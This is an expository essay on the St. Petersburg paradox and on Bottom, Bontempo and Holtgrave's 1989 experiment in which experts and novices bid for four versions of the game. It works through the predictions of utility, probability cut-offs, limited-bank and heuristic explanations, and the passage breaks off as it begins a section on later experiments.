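# Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave's study of how experts and novices value the St. Petersburg game

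## What is the St. Petersburg game, and why might people pay so little for it?

The St. Petersburg game is a gamble on a run of coin tosses. Its expected value is infinite when calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results, yet most people will pay only a few dollars to play. Mathematicians and economists call this mismatch the St. Petersburg paradox and have used it to test theories of risky choice for three centuries. In *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989) reported one of the first documented experiments on the game. They asked experts and novices to bid for it and compared the bids with several of the proposed explanations.

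The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem, using a die, in a 1713 letter that opens the translated *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the coin version in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. In Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli's game, heads on the first toss paid one coin. The modern game usually starts at $2, so their values need doubling to be comparable with present-day bids.

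### The rules and the expected value

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars.

| First heads on toss | Payoff | Probability | Probability × payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1/2 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $4 | 1/4 | $1 | $2 |
| 3 | $8 | 1/8 | $1 | $3 |
| 4 | $16 | 1/16 | $1 | $4 |
| 5 | $32 | 1/32 | $1 | $5 |
| 6 | $64 | 1/64 | $1 | $6 |

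With each further toss, the probability halves and the payoff doubles, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value. The first ten lengths add $10, the first thousand add $1,000, and the sum has no limit because the game has no maximum length. Someone who always maximized expected value would therefore pay any finite price to play. But half of all plays pay $2, three-quarters pay $4 or less, and only one in sixteen pays more than $16.

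### Money that matters less as it accumulates

Cramer thought that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible people by the use they can make of it. In modern terms he was proposing a utility function, a rule that says how much each amount of money is worth to a person. His was concave, meaning that each extra coin is worth less than the one before. He first tried a ceiling: if no sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, gives any further pleasure, the game is worth 13 coins. That still seemed high to him, so he tried the square root. For the game that starts at $2, the expected utility is then

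√2/2 + √4/4 + √8/8 + … = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41,

and the sure sum with the same utility is 2.41 squared, or about $5.83. Economists call such a sum the certainty equivalent. Cramer's own figure, in coins, was 2.9.

Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated 1954), started from an assumption about small gains: the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. Adding up such gains yields a logarithm. For a player who owns nothing, the payoff on toss n has utility log 2ⁿ, which equals n × log 2, so the expected utility of the game is

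log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

The series in the brackets sums to 2. It can be split into 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals 1; 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals 1/2; 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which equals 1/4; and so on, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The expected utility is therefore 2 × log 2, or log 4, so the certainty equivalent is $4.

According to Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, a survey of three centuries of proposed solutions, the 1989 study tested the utility functions of Cramer and Bernoulli on the assumption of zero wealth. This assumption simplifies the calculation but is unrealistic. Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, so he considered a beggar who would not give up begging for less than a hundred ducats to be worth a hundred ducats. He held that nobody has zero wealth unless they are starving to death. Under his function, the value of the game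 rises with the player's wealth, and converted to the $2 game it is about $8 for a player with $200 and about $12 for one with $2,000. If real bids are low, the logarithmic function will therefore fit them better at zero wealth than at higher wealth.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger raised a deeper objection. Suppose that utility is the base-10 logarithm of the payoff, and that the prizes grow much faster than before, with $100 for heads on the first toss, $10,000 on the second, $100 million on the third, and 10 raised to the power 2ⁿ on the nth. The utilities are now 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each toss again adds 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite. Suitably large prizes produce the same result for any utility function that rises without bound, because for every toss there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Within expected utility theory, only a function with an upper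 limit avoids the problem. Many people find such a limit hard to accept for money, though a function can keep rising towards its limit without reaching it, so that every extra dollar still adds some utility.

Menger's argument damages unbounded utility as a general theory of rational choice. It is a much weaker objection to utility as an account of what people bid for the ordinary game, for which logarithmic utility gives a definite price. Bottom and colleagues did not offer anyone the kind of prizes Menger described.

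### Small chances treated as no chance

Nicolas Bernoulli disliked the appeal to utility. In 1728 he told Cramer that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they see a very small probability of winning anything and regard the loss as certain, and that whether they could enjoy a hundred million coins is irrelevant. He had already suggested in 1714 that very improbable cases should count for nothing.

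To find out how improbable a payoff must be before people treat it as impossible, Bernoulli reasoned backwards from the price they would pay. Someone who will not give 20 coins must regard every payoff above 20 as impossible. Those payoffs are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their probabilities add up to 1/32. If that person ignores any probability of 1/32 or less, the 16-coin payoff is also excluded, because its probability is exactly 1/32, and the game is worth 2 coins. In a 1732 letter to Daniel, Bernoulli included the 16-coin payoff and got 2½ coins. In the modern game, the two values are $4 and $5.

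The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon looked to ordinary life for a threshold below which a probability could be ignored. In his 1777 essays, translated into English by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he used mortality tables to put the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within a day at 10,189 to 1. Since a healthy man of that age does not fear dying that day, Buffon concluded that a probability of 1/10,000 or less should count as zero. Money stirs weaker feelings than death, so for money he raised the threshold to about 1/1,000 and stopped counting at the tenth toss.

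Each toss adds $1 to the game's expected value, so a player who ignores everything after toss k values the game at k dollars.

| Proposal | Probabilities ignored | Last toss counted | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Bernoulli, 1732 | 1/64 and below | 5 | $5 |
| Jean d'Alembert, 1764 | 1/128 and below | 6 | $6 |
| Buffon, for money | below about 1/1,000 | 10 | $10 |
| Buffon, in general | 1/10,000 and below | 13 | $13 |
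| Daniel Bernoulli, replying to Buffon | 1/100,000 and below | 16 | $16 |

Daniel Bernoulli wanted a stricter limit because the mortality tables include people who are already ill. The game itself gives no way to decide who is right, and if the threshold can be chosen freely, the theory can be made to fit almost any bid after the fact. Nicolas saw this difficulty and wrote that there is no more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99. Cramer replied that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

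It was also uncertain whether people do ignore small chances. The French economist and mathematician Augustin Cournot reported in 1843 that the French lottery had dropped a prize with odds of one in 44 million because so few people bet on it. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979, by contrast, people give small probabilities too much weight, which would make the game more attractive. Neugebauer points out that the theory can still account for the paradox because it includes a preliminary step in which people discard extremely unlikely outcomes. This again raises Nicolas's problem of where to draw the line, here between the chances people discard and those they overweight.

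### A bank that cannot pay

Buffon had another reason for cutting the game short: nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the first heads came on the thirtieth toss, the player would be owed more than 500 million écus, perhaps as much money as existed in all of France. Counting only thirty tosses, he calculated an expected value of 15 écus, equivalent to $30 in the modern game.

Suppose the bank has only 2ᴺ dollars and pays out all of it if the run lasts longer than N tosses. Each of the first N tosses contributes $1 to the game's expected value. Longer runs have a combined probability of 1/2ᴺ and pay 2ᴺ dollars, so they add another $1, making the game worth N + 1 dollars. Doubling the bank's funds therefore raises the game's value by only $1. With 2²⁰ dollars, a little over a million and the figure Bottom and colleagues used, the game is worth $21. With $1.1 trillion, it is worth $41.

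A limit on what the bank can pay makes the game's expected value finite, but it mostly fails to explain why people offer so little. For the limit to account for a price of $4, a player would have to suspect that the bank could not pay out more than $8.

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised another objection to the argument, which was that the stakes need not be scarce, because the players could use grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen. The economist Paul Samuelson later showed that this reply also has a limit, since the run can always outlast the supply of whatever is being counted. Bertrand's reply works better when the question is about people's motives, because anyone who would offer only a handful of grains for a game played in sand can hardly be worrying about the bank's reserves. John Maynard Keynes had a similar doubt and thought that no sane player would pay the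 full expected value even to an honest opponent.

### Treisman's expectation heuristic

Explanations based on utility, thresholds and limited banks change the inputs to the player's calculation but assume the player calculates correctly. In 1983 the psychologist Michel Treisman suggested that people make a mistake in the calculation itself. In Neugebauer's account of this expectation heuristic, a person works out the game's expected length and then values the game at what it pays for that length.

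Let N be the number of tosses. One toss always takes place, and with probability 1/2 it lands tails and the player is back at the start, so the expected number of tosses satisfies

E[N] = 1 + ½E[N],

which gives E[N] = 2. The game pays f(2) = 2² = $4 for a run of that length, so $4 is the answer. The correct calculation takes the payoff for each possible length first and averages afterwards:

f(E[N]) = 2² = 4, whereas E[f(N)] = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

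Swapping the two steps does no harm when payoffs rise by equal amounts. Nicolas Bernoulli's 1713 letter included such a game, with prizes of 1, 2, 3, 4 coins and so on, alongside the one with doubling prizes. Played by tossing a coin, it pays 2 coins on average, and the shortcut also gives 2. When the payoffs double, long runs raise the average far more than short ones lower it, and the shortcut leaves this out. A habit that works for one kind of gamble would then give a finite value for a similar-looking one whose average payoff is infinite. This makes the proposal psychologically plausible, but the derivation alone is not evidence that anyone reasons this way.

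Under Daniel Bernoulli's theory, a player with no other money values the game at $4, the same amount as a player who makes the mistake Treisman described. The two match because the logarithm of 2ᴺ is N × log 2, so averaging the logarithms of the payoffs amounts to averaging the number of tosses. Bids for the ordinary game cannot distinguish the two explanations, so Bottom and colleagues had to change the payoffs.

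### What anyone had measured before 1989

In what was probably the first experiment in statistics, Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times. The longest game lasted nine tosses. The average payoff was 4.91 écus, or just under $10 in the modern game, and Buffon took about five écus to be a fair price. The experiment did not measure what people would offer to play. His estimate also depended on when he stopped, because the average payoff tends to grow with the number of games. Buffon calculated that about a million games would bring it to nearly ten écus.

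Writers mostly relied on their own sense of what was reasonable to describe the behavior that all these theories were meant to explain. Cramer was sure that nobody sensible would give 20 coins. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in 1980 that "few of us would pay even $25", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998) reports that many commentators agree. These are loose guesses at an upper limit. A bank limited to a few million dollars would explain Hacking's figure quite well.

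In a 1984 finance textbook, Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat reported that most of the students they asked would pay "only two or three dollars" to play. A few would pay as much as eight, and none offered more. Neugebauer notes that they gave no details of how they had put the question, and it is unclear from his account whether the smallest prize was $1 or $2. The expectation heuristic gives a value of $2 if the smallest prize is $1 and $4 if it is $2, and an offer of $2 carries no risk in a game with a $2 minimum. The report does suggest prices far below those expected if people allowed only for the limited funds of a large bank or ignored chances below one in 10,000. But several explanations predict a value of a few dollars, and the report does not show which is right. Bottom and colleagues could still write in 1989 that hardly any of the proposed solutions had been tested empirically.

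## How did the study test the explanations against each other?

Bottom and colleagues asked students (the novices) and professionals in statistics, economics and management science (the experts) to value four versions of the game that used the same coin but different payoffs. According to Neugebauer, each participant wrote down a sealed bid for every version and imagined that these bids were competing in an auction. Nobody paid to play or won anything. In a separate question, the participants said which versions they preferred. Neugebauer does not report how many people took part, the exact wording of the questions or their order. The order matters because people who have just priced four games may consult those prices when they choose between them.

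| First heads on toss | Probability | Standard | Plus-$5 | Plus-$10 | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $7 | $12 | $4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $9 | $14 | $8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $13 | $18 | $16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $21 | $26 | $32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $37 | $42 | $64 |

The player receives the extra $5 or $10 however long the run lasts. Doubling the payoffs adds only $2 for the shortest run but a great deal for long ones. All four versions have an infinite expected value.

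Comparing experts with novices also partly tested Treisman's explanation that low bids come from a mistake in averaging. People who know how to calculate an expected value should make that mistake less often, whereas diminishing utility and indifference to tiny chances should affect statisticians about as much as anyone else. But an expert may remember a textbook answer to the paradox, and Daniel Bernoulli's answer for a player with no other money is $4, the same amount the mistake produces.

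### What each explanation predicts

Besides the expectation heuristic, the study tested the logarithmic and square-root utility functions at zero wealth, two small-probability cut-offs and a bank with limited funds. The cut-offs used thresholds of 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000, taken from writing on risks too small to worry about. Bottom and colleagues counted only the first 14 tosses for the first threshold and the first 20 for the second. The fourteenth toss has a probability of 1/16,384, which is below the first threshold, so applying it strictly would mean stopping at 13, as in Buffon's case, but this changes the game's value by only $1.

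The values in the next table are calculations from this design, not figures copied from the article.

| Explanation | Standard | Plus-$5 | Plus-$10 | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation heuristic | $4 | $9 | $14 | $8 |
| Logarithmic utility, zero wealth | $4 | $9.97 | $15.47 | $8 |
| Square-root utility, zero wealth | $5.83 | $11.79 | $17.31 | $11.66 |
| Cut-off after 14 tosses | $14 | about $19 | about $24 | $28 |
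| Cut-off after 20 tosses | $20 | about $25 | about $30 | $40 |
| Bank with 2²⁰ dollars | $20–21 | $24–26 | $29–31 | $38–40 |

The heuristic predicts that people will value each version at what it pays on the second toss, which is $4 + $5 = $9 in the plus-$5 version.

Logarithmic utility needs the whole series. For the plus-$5 version, using natural logarithms, the expected utility is

½ log 7 + ¼ log 9 + ⅛ log 13 + 1⁄16 log 21 + … ≈ 2.2992,

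and the sum with that utility is e raised to the power 2.2992, or $9.97. The square-root value of the doubled version is quicker to find. Doubling every payoff multiplies its square root by √2, so the expected utility rises from 2.414 to 3.414, and 3.414 squared is $11.66.

With a cut-off after 14 tosses, the original game has an expected value of $14. The plus-$10 version adds $10 to the payoff of every run that counts, which is all but one in 16,384, so its expected value is just under $24.

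The bank's row contains ranges because there are two ways to treat a debt the bank cannot pay in full. The higher figures assume that the bank hands over everything it has. The lower figures include only payoffs the bank can pay in full, which is how Neugebauer describes the study's method.

### How far the bids can separate them

The standard version is enough to distinguish the heuristic from both cut-offs and the limited bank. A bid near $4 is less than a third of the lowest value those three explanations predict. No plausible amount of carelessness would account for so large a gap, but a much earlier cut-off would. Nicolas Bernoulli's threshold of 1/64 gives $5 for the standard game and about $10, $15 and $10 for the others. The study could therefore reject the thresholds in the literature on negligible risks, but not the idea that people ignore small chances.

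The 20-toss cut-off and the bank are practically indistinguishable. Their values never differ by more than $2, because a bank with 2²⁰ dollars runs out of money at about the toss where the player stops counting.

Of the theories in the table, logarithmic utility at zero wealth makes the predictions closest to the heuristic's. The two agree exactly on the standard and doubled versions and differ by 97 cents on the plus-$5 version and $1.47 on the plus-$10 version. Someone who thinks in whole dollars might easily round $9.97 to $10 and then subtract a dollar to allow for a profit. Differences this small can distinguish the theories only if bids are precise, and people bidding on an unfamiliar game usually give round numbers.

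Bottom and colleagues also generalized the game and the heuristic to "coins" with any number of sides. Both theories predict the same value for the unmodified game, and changing the chance of stopping would not separate them if each further toss still multiplied the payoff by the same factor. If the payoff after N tosses is kᴺ, both predict a value of k raised to the expected number of tosses.

There is a further difficulty with the 97 cents. The values at zero wealth are certainty equivalents for someone who already owns the game and has nothing else. A bidder is in a different position, because a bid is a price to pay out of existing money. Let w be the buyer's wealth, X the payoff and u any utility function that rises with wealth. The highest acceptable price b makes the buyer indifferent between playing and keeping the money:

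E[u(w − b + X)] = u(w).

Now add $5 to every payoff and $5 to the price. The buyer ends up with

w − (b + 5) + (X + 5) = w − b + X,

which is exactly what the buyer had before, for every possible run of tosses. The highest acceptable price has therefore risen by exactly $5. The shape of the utility function has dropped out of the argument, and the same holds for an added $10. The buyer only needs enough money or credit to pay.

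A buyer with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would pay at most $10.95, $15.95 and $20.95, and the gaps between these prices are the same as the heuristic's. The extra 97 cents appears only at zero wealth, where the added $5 makes a penniless player slightly richer and so slightly more willing to take a risk. Researchers can therefore learn little about utility from the added sums, even if people bid with perfect precision.

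The overall level of the bids is more informative. Someone with logarithmic utility would pay $4 for the standard game only if that $4 were everything they owned, and a student or professor with even $1,000 should bid almost three times as much. Logarithmic utility of total wealth is therefore a poor explanation of bids near $4. But the zero-wealth calculation can also describe people who judge the winnings separately from the rest of their money. Prospect theory treats gains in much this way, and Neugebauer notes that its concave value function could account for the original game if people weighted the probabilities correctly. The study cannot rule out that kind of utility as easily.

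The effect of doubling the payoffs does depend on wealth. A logarithmic buyer would pay twice as much for the doubled game as one with half the money would pay for the standard game. A buyer with $1,000 should offer about $19.96, or 1.82 times the standard bid. At zero wealth the ratio is exactly two, which is also the ratio given by the heuristic and the cut-offs. The difference between these predictions would be visible at a bid of $11, but hardly at a bid of $4.

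Two other rules give prices close to the heuristic's on all four versions. The psychologist Lola Lopes proposed that people refuse a price that gives them too high a chance of losing money. If the highest chance they accept is one half, they will pay up to $4 for the standard game, because at any higher price they lose whenever the run ends on the first or second toss, which happens three times in four. The same reasoning gives $9, $14 and $8 for the other versions, so no set of bids in this experiment could separate Lopes's rule from Treisman's. Lopes's rule attributes low bids to a dislike of probable losses rather than a mistake about averages. Bottom and colleagues discussed an alternative theory that mimics the expectation heuristic, and Lopes's rule fits that description.

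Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, suggested that the study's data might also fit a median heuristic, in which people value a gamble at its middle outcome. Half of standard games pay $2 and the other half pay $4 or more, so any amount from $2 to $4 is a median. Statisticians conventionally use the midpoint, $3. The midpoints for the other versions are $8, $13 and $6. The doubled version best separates this rule from Treisman's, but the two predictions differ by only $2, and they are the same if people use the upper end of the range.

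The four bids are also not independent evidence for whichever theory they match, because every participant bid on all the versions. Someone who arrived at $4 for the standard game, for whatever reason, could see that each $5 added to every payoff makes the game worth $5 more, and that doubling the payoffs doubles its value. That reasoning gives bids of $9, $14 and $8 for the other versions. Those bids would show that people treated the versions consistently, but most of the evidence about how they valued the game would still come from the first $4 bid.

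### What the preference question adds

The question about preferences depends on a comparison that is only implicit in the bids. The plus-$10 version always pays more than the plus-$5 version, which always pays more than the standard one. The doubled version also always pays more than the standard one, but its rank relative to the plus-$5 and plus-$10 versions is an open question.

Suppose a person values the standard game at v dollars and treats the changes consistently, so that the other versions are worth v + 5, v + 10 and 2v. The doubled version is worth more than the plus-$5 version if v is more than $5, and more than the plus-$10 version if v is more than $10. Someone who follows the heuristic values the standard game at $4 and so ranks the versions plus-$10, plus-$5, doubled, standard, while someone who counts 14 or 20 tosses ranks the doubled version first.

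| Explanation | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Expectation heuristic | Plus-$10, plus-$5, doubled, standard |
| Logarithmic utility, zero wealth | Plus-$10, plus-$5, doubled, standard |
| Square-root utility, zero wealth | Plus-$10, plus-$5, doubled, standard (second and third almost level) |
| Either cut-off, or the limited bank | Doubled, plus-$10, plus-$5, standard |

The question again doesn't separate the heuristic from utility at zero wealth, but it gives a second test against the later cut-offs and the bank, and nobody has to name a price. A buyer with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would still value the plus-$10 version slightly more than the doubled one, at $20.95 against $19.96, while a much richer buyer would value the doubled one more.

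Expected value alone can't rank the four versions, because it is infinite for all of them. A person can instead average the difference between two versions on the same run of tosses. Doubling pays $8, $6 or $2 less than the plus-$10 version if the run ends on the first, second or third toss, and more if it ends later. The plus-$10 version is therefore better in seven games out of eight. But doubling's average advantage over the first k tosses is about k − 10 dollars, which becomes positive after the tenth toss and grows without limit. Between these two versions, a player should therefore choose plus-$10 to get the better result in most games, or doubling to get the higher average.

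Because the same people answered both questions, the researchers could also check whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who bids $8 on the doubled game and $14 on another version, but prefers the doubled game, has not used the same valuation for both questions.

### What bids in an imagined auction can measure

A bid is a direct measure of value only under some auction rules. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, you do best to bid exactly what the game is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. If the winner pays their own bid, someone who bids the full value gains nothing by winning, so a sensible bidder offers less. Neugebauer used the second-price rule in later experiments but does not say which price the participants in the 1989 study imagined paying.

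In the simplest textbook model of an auction in which winners pay their own bids, bidders are indifferent to risk and their values are spread evenly upwards from zero. The best bid is then half of one's value with one rival and two-thirds with two. With two rivals, a bidder with the square-root value of $5.83 would bid $3.89, which could be mistaken for a bid based on the heuristic. Bringing the 14-toss value down to $4 would take a reduction of more than 70 percent, and the largest the model allows is 50 percent, with a single rival. Uncertainty about the auction rule therefore makes the comparison with utility theory less clear but has little effect on the comparison with the cut-offs.

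The guaranteed payments help check whether participants understood the task. The four versions pay at least $2, $7, $12 and $4, so a winning bid below the minimum is sure to make a profit. Someone who bids $5 on the plus-$5 version either has misread the game or is bidding strategically, so the bid is a bad measure of what the game is worth to them.

Using imaginary money let Bottom and colleagues offer a game with no upper limit. Neugebauer thinks a major reason so few people had run experiments on the game was that they could not guarantee to pay the largest prizes. But when the money is imaginary, participants lose nothing by answering carelessly, and a person who would hesitate to hand over $20 may write down that amount without thinking.

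The lack of real stakes matters more for some explanations than for others. Treisman's heuristic describes how people work out a value, which they can do on paper with no money at stake. Explanations that rely on a dislike of losing are harder to test this way, because nobody in the study could lose anything. In a separate experiment with the ordinary game, Hayden and Platt found no significant difference between real and hypothetical bids.

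## What did experts and novices do, and why did they differ?

Bottom and colleagues found that experts and novices both bid in line with Treisman's expectation heuristic, which predicted bids of $4, $9, $14 and $8. According to Neugebauer, the median bids came close to these amounts. When the researchers asked which versions people preferred, the novices' answers still fitted the heuristic, but a plurality of the experts seemed to follow another strategy. Neither the article's abstract nor Neugebauer's survey gives the medians, the size of the plurality, or the version these experts preferred.

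### The bids

A median suits an imagined auction because a single bid of a million dollars hardly changes it. But we can learn little from it about individuals. Bids of $1, $2, $4, $15 and $40 have a median of $4, though only one person bid $4. If the median is near $4, about half the group bid $4 or less, so most people cannot have bid the $14 or $20 that the later cut-offs predict. But the group could have that median even if most people didn't work out the expected number of tosses.

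The experts' bids are harder to interpret than the novices', because specialists in statistics ought to be less prone to the mistake in averaging that Treisman described. Their training may not have prevented the mistake. Or they may have correctly calculated an infinite expected value but, because they still had to name a finite price, chosen one some other way. The agreement between the groups is therefore better evidence that the heuristic describes the bids than that the mistake causes them.

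Neugebauer notes that a 1990 article by J. C. Rivero and colleagues presents the same data. It therefore can't count as a replication.

### The preferences

A plurality is the largest group, even if it is not a majority. In an invented example, if 40 percent of the experts had used one strategy, 35 percent had followed the heuristic and the rest had given scattered answers, the 40 percent would be a plurality. Whatever the real figures were, if another group outnumbered the experts who followed the heuristic, fewer than half of the experts followed it.

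Of the 24 ways to rank the four games without ties, only three never put a game below one that always pays less. All three put plus-$10 above plus-$5 and the standard game last, so they differ only in where they place the doubled version. It comes third under the heuristic and first under the cut-off theories and the limited bank. A person who departs from the heuristic without ranking any game below one that always pays less must therefore either move the doubled version up or call some of the games equal. An expert might have a reason to call them equal, since all four have infinite expected value.

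Moving the doubled version up means accepting a worse result in most plays, since it pays more than the plus-$5 version only a quarter of the time and more than the plus-$10 version only an eighth. Its appeal comes from its payoffs in long runs of tosses. The average payoff from doubling overtakes that of the plus-$5 version when about five tosses are counted, so someone who counts even six or seven has a reason to prefer it.

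Expertise may have affected preferences but not bids because the experts compared the games toss by toss. A statistician can't use expected value to price any of the games, but can still use it to compare two of them this way. The experts' rankings alone couldn't confirm this hypothesis, because someone who simply likes large prizes would rank the games in the same order.

### Reversals between prices and choices

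Bottom and colleagues described the experts' answers as a preference reversal, which means pricing one gamble higher than another but choosing the other. Psychologists had known of such reversals for almost two decades. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

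In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, which were for imaginary money. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 percent) contradicted their choice every time they had chosen the safer bet, by later asking a higher price for the long shot. The opposite contradiction was rare, and 83 percent never asked a higher price for the safer bet after choosing the long shot.

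Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that pricing and choosing make people use the same information differently. People naming a price start with the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the chance of losing, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the chances of winning. One student explained that the long shot's worth had changed when there was nothing to compare it with.

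The bids in the 1989 study were offers to buy, and the effect is weaker when people buy than when they sell. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay. They chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 27 percent of cases, compared with 42.5 percent in the selling experiment, while the opposite reversal rose from 3 to 13 percent. Sellers asked for an average of $3.56 more than the long shots' expected value, while buyers offered slightly less than expected value.

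The experts' behavior fits the general idea that prices and choices come from different processes, but it fits the particular mechanism less easily. The St. Petersburg game has no largest prize from which to start adjusting, and the experts' bids were low. The direction of the reversal is also a problem. The heuristic gives higher bids for the versions with added sums than for the doubled game, which depends more on long runs. If the experts who departed from the heuristic preferred the doubled game, they priced the steadier game higher but chose the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic had not predicted that kind of reversal, and they thought carelessness or a change of strategy during the experiment might best explain it.

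Later work strengthens the general idea. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether reversals arise because people's choices are circular, as when someone prefers one bet to a sum of money, the money to a second bet, and the second bet to the first. They had people choose repeatedly between bets and sure sums, and inferred the value of each bet from those choices. Most of the reversals disappeared, but the usual pattern returned strongly when the same people stated the values directly. So people's choices were largely consistent with one another, and the conflict was between choosing and stating a value. The experiments used ordinary pairs of bets, so they make a similar split plausible for the St. Petersburg game but don't show that it happened there.

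### Reversals without inconsistent values

A person can value two games consistently and still bid more for one while preferring the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledged that expected utility theory permits some of these reversals when people bid to buy, because a buyer subtracts the price from every payoff, while someone choosing between two games pays nothing. This seems to make little difference for the St. Petersburg versions. For someone with logarithmic utility and $1,000, the values of the games when received free differ from their buying prices by less than ten cents, too little to change their order.

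The imagined auction could matter more. Suppose an expert values the standard game at $6 and treats the changes consistently, so that the plus-$5, plus-$10 and doubled versions are worth $11, $16 and $12. Suppose also that the winner pays their own bid, that there is one rival, and that bidders' values are spread evenly upwards from each game's guaranteed payment. For someone indifferent to risk, the best bid is then halfway between that payment and the game's value:

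| Version | Guaranteed payment | Value to this expert | Best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2 | $6 | $4 |
| Plus-$5 | $7 | $11 | $9 |
| Plus-$10 | $12 | $16 | $14 |
| Doubled | $4 | $12 | $8 |

The expectation heuristic predicts exactly these bids. Yet the expert prefers the doubled version to the plus-$5 one, contrary to the heuristic, and neither answer is a mistake. Specialists in economics and management science are more likely than students to bid this way. However, the example depends on a particular auction rule and a single rival, and it explains only a modest departure. Anyone who ranks the doubled version first values the standard game at more than $10 and, under the same assumptions, would bid more than $6 for it.

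### Lopes's rule about losing the fee

Lola Lopes's alternative, which Neugebauer traces to page 145 of the 1989 article, gives the same four prices as the heuristic if people accept at most a one-half chance of losing any part of their fee. The limit doesn't have to be exactly one half, because the chance of a loss changes in steps:

| Highest acceptable chance of a loss | Standard | Plus-$5 | Plus-$10 | Doubled |
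|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | $2 | $7 | $12 | $4 |
| 1/2 to just under 3/4 | $4 | $9 | $14 | $8 |
| 3/4 to just under 7/8 | $8 | $13 | $18 | $16 |
| 7/8 to just under 15/16 | $16 | $21 | $26 | $32 |

Any limit from one half to just under three-quarters reproduces the bids, so people could differ quite a lot in their attitude to losses and still offer the same price.

The rule also offers a simple reason for the experts' reversal, which is that bidding puts a fee at risk and saying which game is preferable does not. An expert might limit the chance of a loss when bidding and think about long runs when there is nothing to pay. On this account, the novices either based their answers to the second question on their bids or ranked the games by their usual payout, which would give the same order.

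The rule is too strict as a general theory of gambling because it ignores how much a player might win or lose. Someone with a limit of one half would refuse to pay $5 for the game even if heads on the third toss paid a million dollars. The rule is more believable for the ordinary game, in which heads on the third toss pays $8.

### Coins with more than two sides

Lopes's rule and the expectation heuristic give the same value for all four versions because the coin is fair. The expected number of tosses is two, and the second toss also gives the highest payoff that a player reaches at least half the time. If the chance that a toss ends the game were different, the two rules could give different values.

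The many-sided "coins" in the 1989 article, which have z sides, offer a way to do this. As an illustration, suppose that one side ends the game and the others continue it, so that each toss is the last with probability 1/z. The calculation that gives two expected tosses for an ordinary coin then becomes

T = 1 + (1 − 1/z)T,

so the expected number of tosses, T, is z. With a three-sided coin, the heuristic uses the payoff on the third toss. If payoffs still start at $2 and double, that is $8.

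Lopes's rule gives a lower price. A player who pays $4 loses money only if the game ends on the first toss, which has a probability of 1/3. A player who pays $8 loses money if it ends on either of the first two, which has a probability of

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

This is more than one half, so the highest acceptable price is $4, the payoff on the second toss. The gap is wider for coins with more sides.

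| Sides | Expectation heuristic | Lopes's rule, limit of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Toss 2: $4 | Toss 2: $4 |
| 3 | Toss 3: $8 | Toss 2: $4 |
| 4 | Toss 4: $16 | Toss 3: $8 |
| 6 | Toss 6: $64 | Toss 4: $16 |

The game in the last row ends when a die shows a six, much like the game in Nicolas Bernoulli's problem of 1713. Even rough bids would show a difference between $64 and $16. All the games in the table have the infinite expected value that makes the original puzzling. Comparing them would not distinguish Lopes's rule from a median heuristic that uses the upper end of the range, because the two rules are the same when the limit is one half.

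The participants bid only on games with an ordinary coin, so the study's data cannot settle the matter. Bottom and colleagues concluded that no single solution was yet rich enough to explain the paradox. Their conclusion is strongest against theories that assign each game a single value for every question, since the experts' bids and preferences seem to require at least two values. It is weaker if the aim is only to predict what people will offer for the game, because one rule described both groups' bids.

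## Have later experiments supported the study's explanation?

Later experiments have confirmed that people offer very little for the St. Petersburg game, even when real money is at stake. The experiments give less support to Treisman's explanation. His rule predicts amounts close to most of the later bids, but it predicts poorly when people play many games in a row or have to pay the prizes instead of winning them.

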